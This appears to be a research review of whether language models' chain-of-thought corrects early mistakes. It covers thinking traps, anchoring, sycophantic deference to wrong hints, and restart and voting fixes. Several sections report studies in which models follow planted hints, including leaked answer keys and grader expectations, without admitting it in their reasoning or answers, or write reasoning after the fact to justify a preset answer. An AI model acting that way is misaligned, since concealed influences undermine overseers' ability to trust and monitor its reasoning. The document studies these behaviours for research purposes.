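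The larger dataset that Chen and colleagues built for training also includes successful runs. It has 591 runs on 200 problems that three of the four models solved, and 313 of these runs contained a trap. Each problem had only one failed run, so at most 200 of the trapped runs ended wrong and at least 113 ended right. Before this count, the researchers had discarded 406 runs, across all problems, in which the judge found a trap that the model never escaped but the final answer was right. Many traps were therefore escapable or harmless. Early traps were also easier to escape than late ones, which doesn't fit the idea that the earliest errors do the most lasting harm.

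The failed visual puzzles in *TuringSpace* have the same selection problem, but its effect can be bounded. The three models dropped their wrong belief in only 22 of the 293 failures (7.5 per cent). They made 375 attempts in total, so 82 succeeded. Even if every success had begun with a wrong belief that the model later dropped, the correction rate would be 104 of 375 attempts, or 28 per cent, which is almost four times the reported rate but still not high.

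In the same study, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps in 68 per cent of failures. In 74 per cent, instead of correcting the belief, the model reported a detail that was not in the screenshot but made the picture seem to fit it. These false details appeared in 85 per cent of the longest quarter of failures, compared with 58 per cent of the shortest quarter. Longer text gives more chances for a false detail, and harder puzzles probably produce longer text, so length may not be the cause. Almost all the switches to the right belief came only after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved, which suggests that the models responded more to new evidence on the screen than to doubts raised in their own reasoning.

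More reasoning did help some other models in the same study when the sample included solved puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6 per cent of puzzles at the lowest reasoning effort setting and 74.4 per cent at the highest. GPT-6 Astra rose from 67.2 to 83.2 per cent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed. The scores don't show whether the gains came from correcting wrong beliefs or from forming fewer of them.

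### Bias or missing knowledge?

A model may repeat a wrong answer because its first leaning distorts its reasoning, or because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. Wan and colleagues, like Shen and Yao, obtained the direct answer separately from the reasoning, so that answer was not in the model's context when it reasoned. A wrong answer that appeared both times may reflect the same gap in knowledge.

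There is good evidence that many wrong first leanings come from missing knowledge. When Wan and colleagues supplied the facts needed for StrategyQA, all three models' direct accuracy, measured before any reasoning, rose by 12 to 14 points. Even when Chen and colleagues removed a wrong commitment by restarting runs from just before the trap, three of their models still failed more than 80 per cent of the time.

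Shen and Yao's work supports the same conclusion. They took 106 questions on which Qwen3-8B's partway and final answers disagreed, from a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. A panel of three fresh runs of the same model got 25 per cent of them right, while a panel of three different models got 55 per cent right. The fresh runs had not seen the earlier answers, so the earlier reasoning cannot have misled them. Their errors must come from what the model knows or how it tends to approach such questions.

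But missing knowledge can't easily explain the 36 *TuringSpace* failures in which the model worked out the correct solution and then returned to its original belief. In one puzzle, it calculated where a falling block would land and stated this as its conclusion, but submitted the cell it had chosen first because it was unsure how far the block would fall. The model invented visual details in 86 per cent of these 36 attempts, compared with 55 per cent of the 31 in which it never questioned its belief.

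Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct first leaning. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) tracked the probabilities Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave to the answer options while reasoning about image questions it ultimately got wrong. Before any reasoning, the right option was slightly ahead on average, at 0.285 against 0.268 for the model's eventual answer. A quarter of the way through, the right option had fallen behind, at 0.266 against 0.285, and it stayed behind. The initial lead was tiny, and the sample excludes every question where a correct leaning survived, so this doesn't show that reasoning does harm overall. Only 33.8 per cent of the errors had settled on the final wrong option by the midpoint of the reasoning.

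## Does reasoning resist a wrong answer suggested in the prompt?

A prompt can also suggest a wrong answer, for example when a user writes "I think the answer might be B". Reasoning usually reduces the suggestion's influence but seldom eliminates it, and in one model reasoning increased it.

### The pull with and without reasoning

In early work on this question, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) suggested an answer in the prompt or gave examples in which the right answer was always (A). Either cue could lead a model to choose a wrong answer and justify it in its reasoning. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the reasoning never mentioned the cues. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) later used the same kind of suggestion to train models against biased reasoning.

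To tell whether reasoning reduces the pull or adds to it, one has to test the same models with and without it. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, did this with six models and about 3,000 questions, mostly from exams and mathematics. They first recorded each model's answer to a neutral prompt. Then they added a suggestion that named a different, wrong answer and came either from the user or from "a Stanford professor". The table shows how often models gave up a right answer for the suggested one:

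| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |

Reasoning reduced the influence of the wrong hint in five of the six models, often by more than half. However, o3-mini is a poor test of this effect because it reasons before answering even when the prompt asks for a direct answer.

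Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, was swayed more often when it reasoned, even on questions it had first got wrong. The grouping of questions could have contributed to this increase, but not by enough to explain it. If the researchers grouped the questions separately for each mode, reasoning would have moved some harder questions from the "wrong" group to the "right" one, which can raise the rate in both groups even if no single question becomes easier to sway. But even if Claude had solved every question with reasoning, its overall rate for user suggestions would have been 17 per cent. The rate for its direct answers would match that only if fewer than 47 per cent of them had been right under the neutral prompt, which is unlikely for this model.

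Most models were easier to sway when their neutral answer was wrong. The researchers say that reasoning protects right answers more than wrong ones, but their table doesn't clearly support this. Among the five models that reasoning helped, the rate of swayed answers fell by more percentage points for wrong answers than for right ones in seven of ten comparisons.

Models also followed suggestions more often on questions of opinion, where there is no right answer to work out. Two studies of other cues fit this pattern. One of them, *More or Less Wrong* (2025), tested comparisons in which the prompt stressed a word such as "less". Free-form reasoning greatly reduced errors in the direction of the cue, to below 30 per cent in most cases. When models had to put their reasoning in a fixed format, they often calculated correctly but phrased the answer with the stressed word, and so chose the wrong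 label.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how much an option's position affected economic choices, which depend on preference. With reasoning, the estimated position bias grew in three of four small models (from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B) and changed direction in the fourth, from 0.31 to −1.14. Reasoning also generally made the choices more deterministic, which may explain part of the growth.

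### Following a hint and admitting it

Following a hint isn't always bad reasoning, because an expert's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and each of three other options 0.1. A professor who is right nine times in ten, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, chooses B. The probability of B is now

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.7\times\frac{0.1}{3}+2\times 0.1\times\frac{0.1}{3}}=0.75,$$

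so the model should switch. It goes wrong in these experiments because the researchers make the professor wrong every time. Whether the model admits that the hint decided its answer is a separate matter, and a model can do badly on one measure and well on the other.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to measure how often two reasoning models admit to using a hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

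Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints that always named a wrong option. A model followed a hint if it gave the hinted answer after giving a different one without the hint. The rates of following below are calculated from the published counts:

| Hint | Followed | Admitted, when followed | Followed without admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key obtained through unauthorised access | 54% | 79% | 11% |
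| Answer expected by the automatic grader | 47% | 78% | 11% |
| Opinion of a Stanford professor | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 26% | 70% | 8% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 11% | 36% | 7% |

The sixth hint only moved the wrong option to first place. Models switched to that option in about 3 per cent of runs, so chance probably explains few of the switches under the other hints. The professor's opinion was only the third most effective hint, but models followed it without mentioning it more often than any other.

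The admission rates depend heavily on how they are judged. Those in the table come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young's other method counts certain key phrases as admissions and sends only unclear cases to a panel of models. It put admission of the professor's hint at 97 per cent instead of 54, probably because models often mention the professor without saying that the opinion determined their answer. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 75 per cent by Claude's judgement, almost twice the figure from Chen, Benton and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model could explain the difference.

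The models also acknowledge the hint much less often in the visible answer than in the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the 12 models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of answers. gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93 per cent of reasoning texts and in no answers. Young calls this suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

Current closed models still follow wrong hints. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4 used clues in the prompt far less than earlier models, and in some settings almost never. But in 2026 researchers retested the six hints from 2025 on thirty models, including ten Claude, ten GPT and four Gemini models, and every model followed some wrong hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always ignored the user's opinion, but it followed a black square beside the wrong option on 24 per cent of the eligible questions,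 and it followed leaked grading code even more often. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints.

Admission rates for these models are less reliable than the rates at which they follow the hint. The GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit an admission that was in the full reasoning. Rates of following don't have this problem because they are based on the final answer.

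### False equations from users

A user can also suggest a wrong method instead of a wrong answer. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) added false equations to 400 mathematics questions as the user's "initial thoughts". One question asks for the depth of a canal that is 14 metres wide at the top and 8 metres wide at the bottom, with a cross-section of 550 square metres. The user suggests that the area equals the depth times the difference between the widths, instead of the depth times their average, which gives a depth of about 92 metres instead of 50.

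The researchers kept only questions that the model had solved without the equation. The first three models in the table had no reasoning training, and the other four are reasoning models:

| Model | No equation | False equation | False equation, told to correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
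| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 89.3% | 74.5% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.6% | 91.1% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.2% | 84.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 90.2% | 33.6% | 77.1% |

Three of the reasoning models resisted fairly well, and even the 1.5B model did better than Llama-3.2-90B. DeepSeek-R1 did badly until the prompt told it to correct errors. Without that instruction, its accuracy was almost the same as when the prompt told it to follow the user's information (33.5 per cent), so it probably treated the equation as part of the task. This may be why these losses are so large even though Tsui found that models correct an error in a user's message more readily than the same error in their own text.

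The researchers also tracked how models handled the false equations in their reasoning. Without special instructions, models followed the false equation in 41.75 per cent of solutions and tried to correct it in 14.5 per cent, and only about two thirds of those corrections were right. When told to correct errors, models attempted a correction in 83 per cent of solutions but made a right one in only 48.25 per cent of all solutions. For Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction raised attempts from 2.25 to 51.5 per cent, but nearly all of them were wrong and the model's accuracy fell.

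To test whether timing matters, the researchers inserted an accurate correction at different points in the reasoning of three Llama models. A correction in the first step raised accuracy from 38 to about 71 per cent for the 3B model and from 38 to about 77 per cent for the 11B model; both scored 88 per cent without the false equation. The 1B model gained only about 6 points. Later corrections helped less, and for the 1B model a correction after the first tenth of the steps could be worse than none. By the time a late correction appears, the model has already calculated with the false equation, whereas von Recum and colleagues' late errors came after sound reasoning.

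Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples that correct a false equation in the first step. Its accuracy with false equations rose from 85.6 to 95.1 per cent, or to 95.7 per cent with the instruction added. Its accuracy without any equation fell from 98.0 to between 95 and 96 per cent. The tuned model tried to correct the user every time. With the instruction, 80 per cent of its corrections were right, so at least 15 per cent of its solutions must have reached the right answer despite a wrong correction.

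A model that rejects every equation from a user would do well on this test, because the comparison questions contained no equations. The researchers would have had to include some correct equations to show that the model had learned to tell them from wrong ones. Training also helped the smaller models much less. Llama-3.2-3B reached 44 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when the researchers wrote the correction for it, so it may have learned to object without learning to identify what is wrong.

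### Holding on to an earlier answer

In a long conversation, the wrong answer a model has to resist may be its own earlier answer, which was right until new facts arrived. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested this with made-up words so models couldn't rely on memory. A conversation might state that glims usually have stripes and that Tavo is a glim, then add that Tavo is an exception. After each new fact, the model labels the conclusion as holding, failing or unknown.

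The researchers looked at turns where the model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after supporting and contradicting facts:

$$\text{bias gap}=\text{accuracy after support}-\text{accuracy after contradiction}.$$

They call a positive gap confirmation bias and found a statistically significant one in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. One of these gaps, for Qwen3-32B with extended thinking on rules with exceptions, was only 0.008, which is too small to matter. At the other extreme, GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.94 on the same rules because it answered correctly after only 3.5 per cent of contradicting facts.

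"Confirmation bias" may be too strong a name for what the gap measures. A model that ignored all new facts and always repeated "yes" would have a gap of 1 without treating contradicting facts any differently from supporting ones. Changing from "yes" to "unknown" when the rules required "no" would also add to the gap, even though the model had given up its first answer.

*Anchoring*, the share of cases in which the right answer changed but the model kept its initial one, is a more direct measure of persistence. On rules with exceptions, Qwen3-32B anchored in 48.3 per cent of cases without extended thinking and 3.2 per cent with it. Both modes used the same weights, so this is unusually good evidence for the effect of reasoning. But reasoning doesn't always help this much. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, anchored in only 2 per cent of cases but still had a bias gap of 0.67. It identified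 95.4 per cent of the contradicting facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right new answer after only 20.3 per cent of them.

### Many small nudges or a decision made in advance?

A hint can change a model's answer even when the reasoning never mentions it. Macar and colleagues argue that the hint does this by shifting many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to go back and check. They call this *nudged reasoning*. On this view, the reasoning does produce the answer, but the hint biases each step.

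Small nudges can add up over a chain of reasoning. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chain contains 21 independent choices and the model gives whichever of two answers most of them favour. If each choice has a 0.4 probability of favouring the wrong answer, the model gives that answer 17 per cent of the time. If a hint raises the probability to 0.5, the model gives the wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, although no single choice would look suspicious.

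Macar and colleagues tested the idea on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using exam questions with a professor's wrong opinion as the hint. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the first sentence of the chain into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time. The more text they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The copied text therefore carries the hint's influence even when the hint is absent from the prompt.

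The gradual rise is weaker evidence for nudging than it looks, because the researchers chose chains that ended on the hinted answer. In any chain, hinted or not, the probability of the final answer has to rise towards 1 by the end. Copying unhinted chains that ended on the same wrong answers would have shown how much of the rise was due to the hint. The count of the word "Wait" doesn't depend on the choice of chains in the same way. The model wrote it 30 per cent less often after seeing a hint, which suggests that hints reduce checking as well as changing the arguments.

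The researchers found a similar result when the prompt suggested no answer. Qwen3-8B judged identical CVs under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. On average, the kinds of sentence in its reasoning statistically accounted for 77.5 per cent of the names' effect on its decisions.

The rival explanation is that the model settles on an answer first and then writes reasoning to justify it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple linear probe could read the final answer from a model's activations before the reasoning began. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer, and the model then sometimes invented facts to support the new answer or drew a conclusion that didn't follow. This shows that an early leaning can affect the result. But because the push continued while the model wrote, it could also have worked by nudging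 one choice after another, so the experiment doesn't rule out the other explanation.

Replacing a model's written reasoning tests whether its answer depends on that reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) did this with models that reason about images and had given in to pressure from a user. On a task that needed a lot of reasoning, restoring what a model had written without pressure recovered most of the correct answers it had lost. This is good evidence that the answer depends on the text, although a model may simply copy a conclusion if the restored text contains one.

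In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) similarly found that a hint can act partly through reasoning that never mentions it. They also argue that many omissions are incomplete explanations, because models often mention the hint when enough chains are sampled. With a professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B had a close to 90 per cent chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 chains. But a model that mentions a hint in only 13 per cent of chains would reach 89 per cent in 16 tries, so the result shows that the model can mention the hint but not that the chains omitting it are faithful summaries.

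Both accounts seem to be partly right. Feng, Chen and colleagues used the activations of three small models to estimate which answer each model favoured as it wrote. The models already favoured the suggested answer before they wrote the first word, as the rival account predicts, but this preference could still change as they reasoned. Models that moved away from the suggestion rarely wrote that it was wrong. When models moved towards it, they often made calculation errors, invented facts or contradicted themselves in ways that supported the suggested answer.

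## What makes correction more likely?

A model corrects more errors when a researcher adds a word such as "Wait" right after the error. This works very well when the model would otherwise have stopped there, but much less well after a complete but wrong solution. Restarting from before the error works better than continuing after it, but can discard good reasoning.

### Adding "Wait"

Tsui added "Wait" after the planted errors in the answers of his 14 models without reasoning. The blind spot fell by 89.3 per cent on average. The table shows the average share of right final answers with "Wait" and two other words:

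| Errors | Nothing added | "However" | "But" | "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 89.7% | 92.2% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Word problems | 18.3% | 60.2% | 61.1% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 43.8% | 43.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The 89.3 per cent figure overstates how much "Wait" reduces the blind spot on the hardest problems. The blind spot is the gap between a model's accuracy on the user's errors and its accuracy on its own. On the trivial questions, "Wait" made models more accurate on their own errors than on the user's, which lowers the average blind spot. On the harder mathematics, the averages in the table imply a reduction of about 72 per cent, and half the answers were still wrong.

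Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" to the end of their seeded thoughts. Accuracy after incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts rose by 15 to 34 percentage points, but still reached at most about half of what the models achieved without a seed. Accuracy after the other seeded thoughts rose by 2 to 13 points.

Von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after each of their changes on the logic puzzles. These are the average gains in majority robustness, in percentage points:

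| Text before "Wait" | Change at 10% of the chain | Change at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Wrong step | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Invented fact | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Paraphrase | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Unrelated opening | 20.5 | 6.7 |

Much of the difference between the studies comes from how much room each left for improvement. An early wrong step lowered average accuracy on the logic puzzles by only 1.9 points compared with a correct step, so undoing it could not have raised accuracy much. The unrelated openings lowered accuracy far more, and "Wait" helped far more. QwQ-32B gained at most 0.3 points on average across all the changes, perhaps because it hardly needs the cue. In Tsui's tests, this model began 72.5 per cent of its continuations with an unprompted "Wait" after an error in a word problem.

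The cue left much of the loss in Yang and colleagues' experiment, even though there was plenty of room for improvement. A more likely reason than lack of room is that their models failed in a different way from Tsui's. Many of Tsui's models stopped after the error, which is hard to do after "Wait". A model that continues from an entire wrong solution also has to reject a worked argument that stays in its input. The two studies also use different baselines. Yang and colleagues compare the result with solving the question from scratch, whereas Tsui compares it with reading the same error in a user's message, which may itself do some harm.

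When Yang and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt to spot and correct mistakes, accuracy changed by only −5 to +2 points. Unlike the cue, which follows the wrong thought and starts the re-examination, the instruction comes before the wrong thought. An instruction did greatly help DeepSeek-R1 with users' false equations, but it also made clear whether the model was supposed to follow the user.

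"Wait" could also make a model abandon a right answer. Von Recum and colleagues found almost no harm from it after a correct step, where it changed majority robustness by between −0.04 and +0.57 points. However, their measure counts a problem as solved even if three of the eight runs fail, so it could miss some harm. A correct step in the middle of a chain also differs from a finished right answer. Tsui's benchmark contains only wrong answers, and Yang and colleagues left needless re-evaluation to future work. In an earlier test, Liao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a correct solution followed by "Alternatively", and it still finished with a wrong answer in 28.6 per cent of runs, though the test doesn't isolate the effect of that word.

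### Restarting from before the error

"Wait" leaves the wrong text in place. Chen and colleagues, who studied thinking traps, tested removing it. They cut chains of thought at the trap, at a later passage where the model had questioned or checked its work, or at a random point, and had the model continue from there. The table shows how often the new continuations reached the right answer:

| Model | Cut at the trap | Cut at a later check | Cut at random |
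|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the wrong commitment helped all three models and more than doubled the success rate of gpt-oss-20b. Part of the advantage may come from cutting the text earlier, because a restart that keeps less text can change more.

In ordinary use nobody has marked the trap, so the researchers built a system to find it, called Trap-Aware Adaptive Restart:

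1. The model writes a chain of thought, and a program splits it into paragraphs.
2. A second model with 4 billion parameters predicts which paragraph contains the trap and estimates the probability $p$ that the first model would escape by continuing.
3. If $p$ is at least 0.6, the system leaves the chain alone. If $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.6, it cuts the chain just before the trap and lets the model continue with its usual settings.
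4. If $p$ is 0.1 or less, it makes the same cut but raises the temperature or adds a request to rethink the problem from scratch.

The second model learned from 3,661 labelled chains and doesn't see the right answer when the system is in use. These are the average results on five benchmarks of competition mathematics and science:

| Model | Ordinary runs | With restarts | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
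| Qwen3-4B | 48.9% | 50.6% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 64.5% | 69.1% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.0% | 68.5% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.6% | 79.2% | 20% |

Only the 8B model gained much. Differences of a point or two could be chance, since an AIME set has only 30 problems. The extra tokens might also have produced some improvement if used in another way.

With restarts, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 89.2 to 84.2 per cent, which suggests that the restarts spoiled more answers than they corrected. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in locating traps and to the disruption of chains that were nearly right.

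Restarting too readily also hurt gpt-oss-20b. On the four benchmarks in this comparison, the model averaged 71.5 per cent in ordinary runs, 69.1 per cent when the system restarted at every detected trap, and 73.9 per cent when the system restarted selectively. Cutting the reasoning at a fixed point a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through gave 72.6 to 73.1 per cent, so finding the trap added only about one percentage point for this model.

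### Choosing among several chains

Another approach is to run many chains of thought and rely on the best ones, usually by majority vote, which takes the most common final answer. Liao and colleagues reduce the computation this requires by discarding weak starts. The model writes 64 different starts of 512 tokens each. A process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, rates the last step of each start. The model then completes the 16 highest-scoring starts, and a majority vote over their answers decides the result.

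In tests with four reasoning models on four benchmarks, this kept accuracy about the same while using up to 70 per cent fewer tokens. The saving follows from the design. If a full chain has $L$ tokens on average, the cost relative to 64 full chains is

$$\frac{16L+48\times 512}{64L}=\frac{1}{4}+\frac{384}{L},$$

or about 29 per cent for chains of 10,000 tokens. Most of the saving comes from finishing fewer chains, so the scoring is worthwhile only if the 16 chosen starts do better than 16 random ones would.

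Pruning doesn't correct a chain or make a right one wrong, and it can't help if every chain starts badly. It could still change the result of the vote from right to wrong if the reward model scores a plausible wrong approach higher than a clumsy right one.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, instead test each finished chain by cutting it after 75 per cent of its tokens and having the model write a new ending. If the new ending gives the same answer, that answer gets a full vote. Otherwise, the old and new answers each get a smaller vote, such as a quarter. They then choose the answer with the largest total.

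Right answers returned more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. With gpt-oss-120b on a set of science olympiad questions, right answers returned 66.0 per cent of the time and wrong ones 22.3 per cent. The gap was much smaller for a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the same questions, at 45.0 against 37.5 per cent. The method typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting to reach the accuracy at which ordinary voting levels off, and at best 21 times fewer.

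The researchers also prove that with only two possible answers, their method can find the right one even when most chains are wrong. This proof is less useful than it looks. Let $\Phi$ be the probability that the model reaches the right answer from a given cut point, and let $p$ be its average. When the two answers differ, both get the same vote, so only matching pairs affect the result. The share of pairs that are both right, minus the share that are both wrong, is

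$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]-\mathbb{E}[(1-\Phi)^2]=2p-1.$$

The right answer therefore wins only if $p$ is above one half, exactly as in an ordinary vote. The proof treats $p$ and the two return rates as independent, but they are tied together if the model writes both endings in the same way. (This calculation ignores any effect of cutting each chain at a share of its own length.)

The benefit must therefore come from problems with more than two possible answers, where wrong answers can scatter. Suppose that 30 per cent of chains always lead to the right answer. From the other 70 per cent, the model gives one popular wrong answer half the time and otherwise gives various rare ones. An ordinary vote picks the popular wrong answer, by 35 per cent to 30. If a matching pair counts as 1 and an unmatched answer as a quarter, the right answer scores 0.30 per chain and the popular wrong one scores

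$$0.7\times 0.25+0.7\times 0.5\times\tfrac{1}{4}\approx 0.26,$$

so the right answer now wins.

The same weighting can turn a right result into a wrong one if the model returns to a particular error more reliably than to the right answer. This is a real risk, because gpt-oss-120b repeated 61.7 per cent of its wrong answers on the 2025 AIME. The method measures how firmly a chain leads to its answer, which is only indirect evidence that the answer is right.

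### Letting another model continue

Von Recum and colleagues also tested whether a stronger model could rescue a weaker one. They changed a chain of thought 30 per cent of the way through, then had either the original model or a different one continue. The table shows majority robustness:

| Model that continues | Chain begun by the 1.5B model | Chain begun by the 8B model | Chain begun by QwQ-32B |
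|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

Changing the model that continued the reasoning shifted results by about 32 points, while changing the model that wrote the opening shifted them by only 2 or 3. A weak model's opening therefore did little lasting harm, at least on problems that all the models had solved before. However, QwQ-32B could have solved these problems from scratch, and the experiment doesn't show that the opening saved it any work.

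In the opposite swap, the 1.5B model took over QwQ-32B's chains and failed on about a third of the problems, almost all of which QwQ-32B would have solved. The small model did slightly worse when it continued its own openings, so its main problem was finishing the solution rather than coping with unfamiliar text.

### Training by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using rewards for text the model has written. Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, an early method for self-correction, in 2024. According to von Recum and colleagues, SCoRe trains a model to improve on its first answer in a second attempt. S²R, from 2025, rewards a model for both checking and correcting its answers, and it improved mathematical reasoning with limited training data.

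Rewarding the final answer has an advantage over using a fixed cue, because it penalises spoiling a right answer as well as rewarding the repair of a wrong one. But higher final accuracy after training does not by itself show that a model has learned to correct itself, because training can also raise accuracy by improving first answers alone. Suppose a model spoils 5 per cent of its right first answers and repairs 20 per cent of its wrong ones. If training raises the share of right first answers from 60 to 70 per cent but leaves those two rates unchanged, final accuracy still rises from 65 to 72.5 per cent.

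Tests with planted errors avoid this problem because every run starts from a mistake. Averaged over Tsui's three sets of errors, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 recovered in 90.8 per cent of cases, compared with 56.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Phi-4-reasoning-plus recovered in 70.7 per cent and Phi-4 in 32.5 per cent. Yet adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3 to 90.2 per cent and Phi-4 to 70.1 per cent without further training. For errors like these, reasoning training seems mainly to have made the models use an ability they already had. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because reasoning models can also learn from written examples, and fine-tuning on such examples reduced the blind spot by itself.

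Reinforcement learning hasn't made recovery reliable. LG trained its EXAONE Deep models this way, yet they often failed to recover from irrelevant text in tests by Yang and colleagues and by von Recum and colleagues. The experimenters planted an error or a distraction in every run, so these tests don't show whether the training also made models more likely to abandon right answers.
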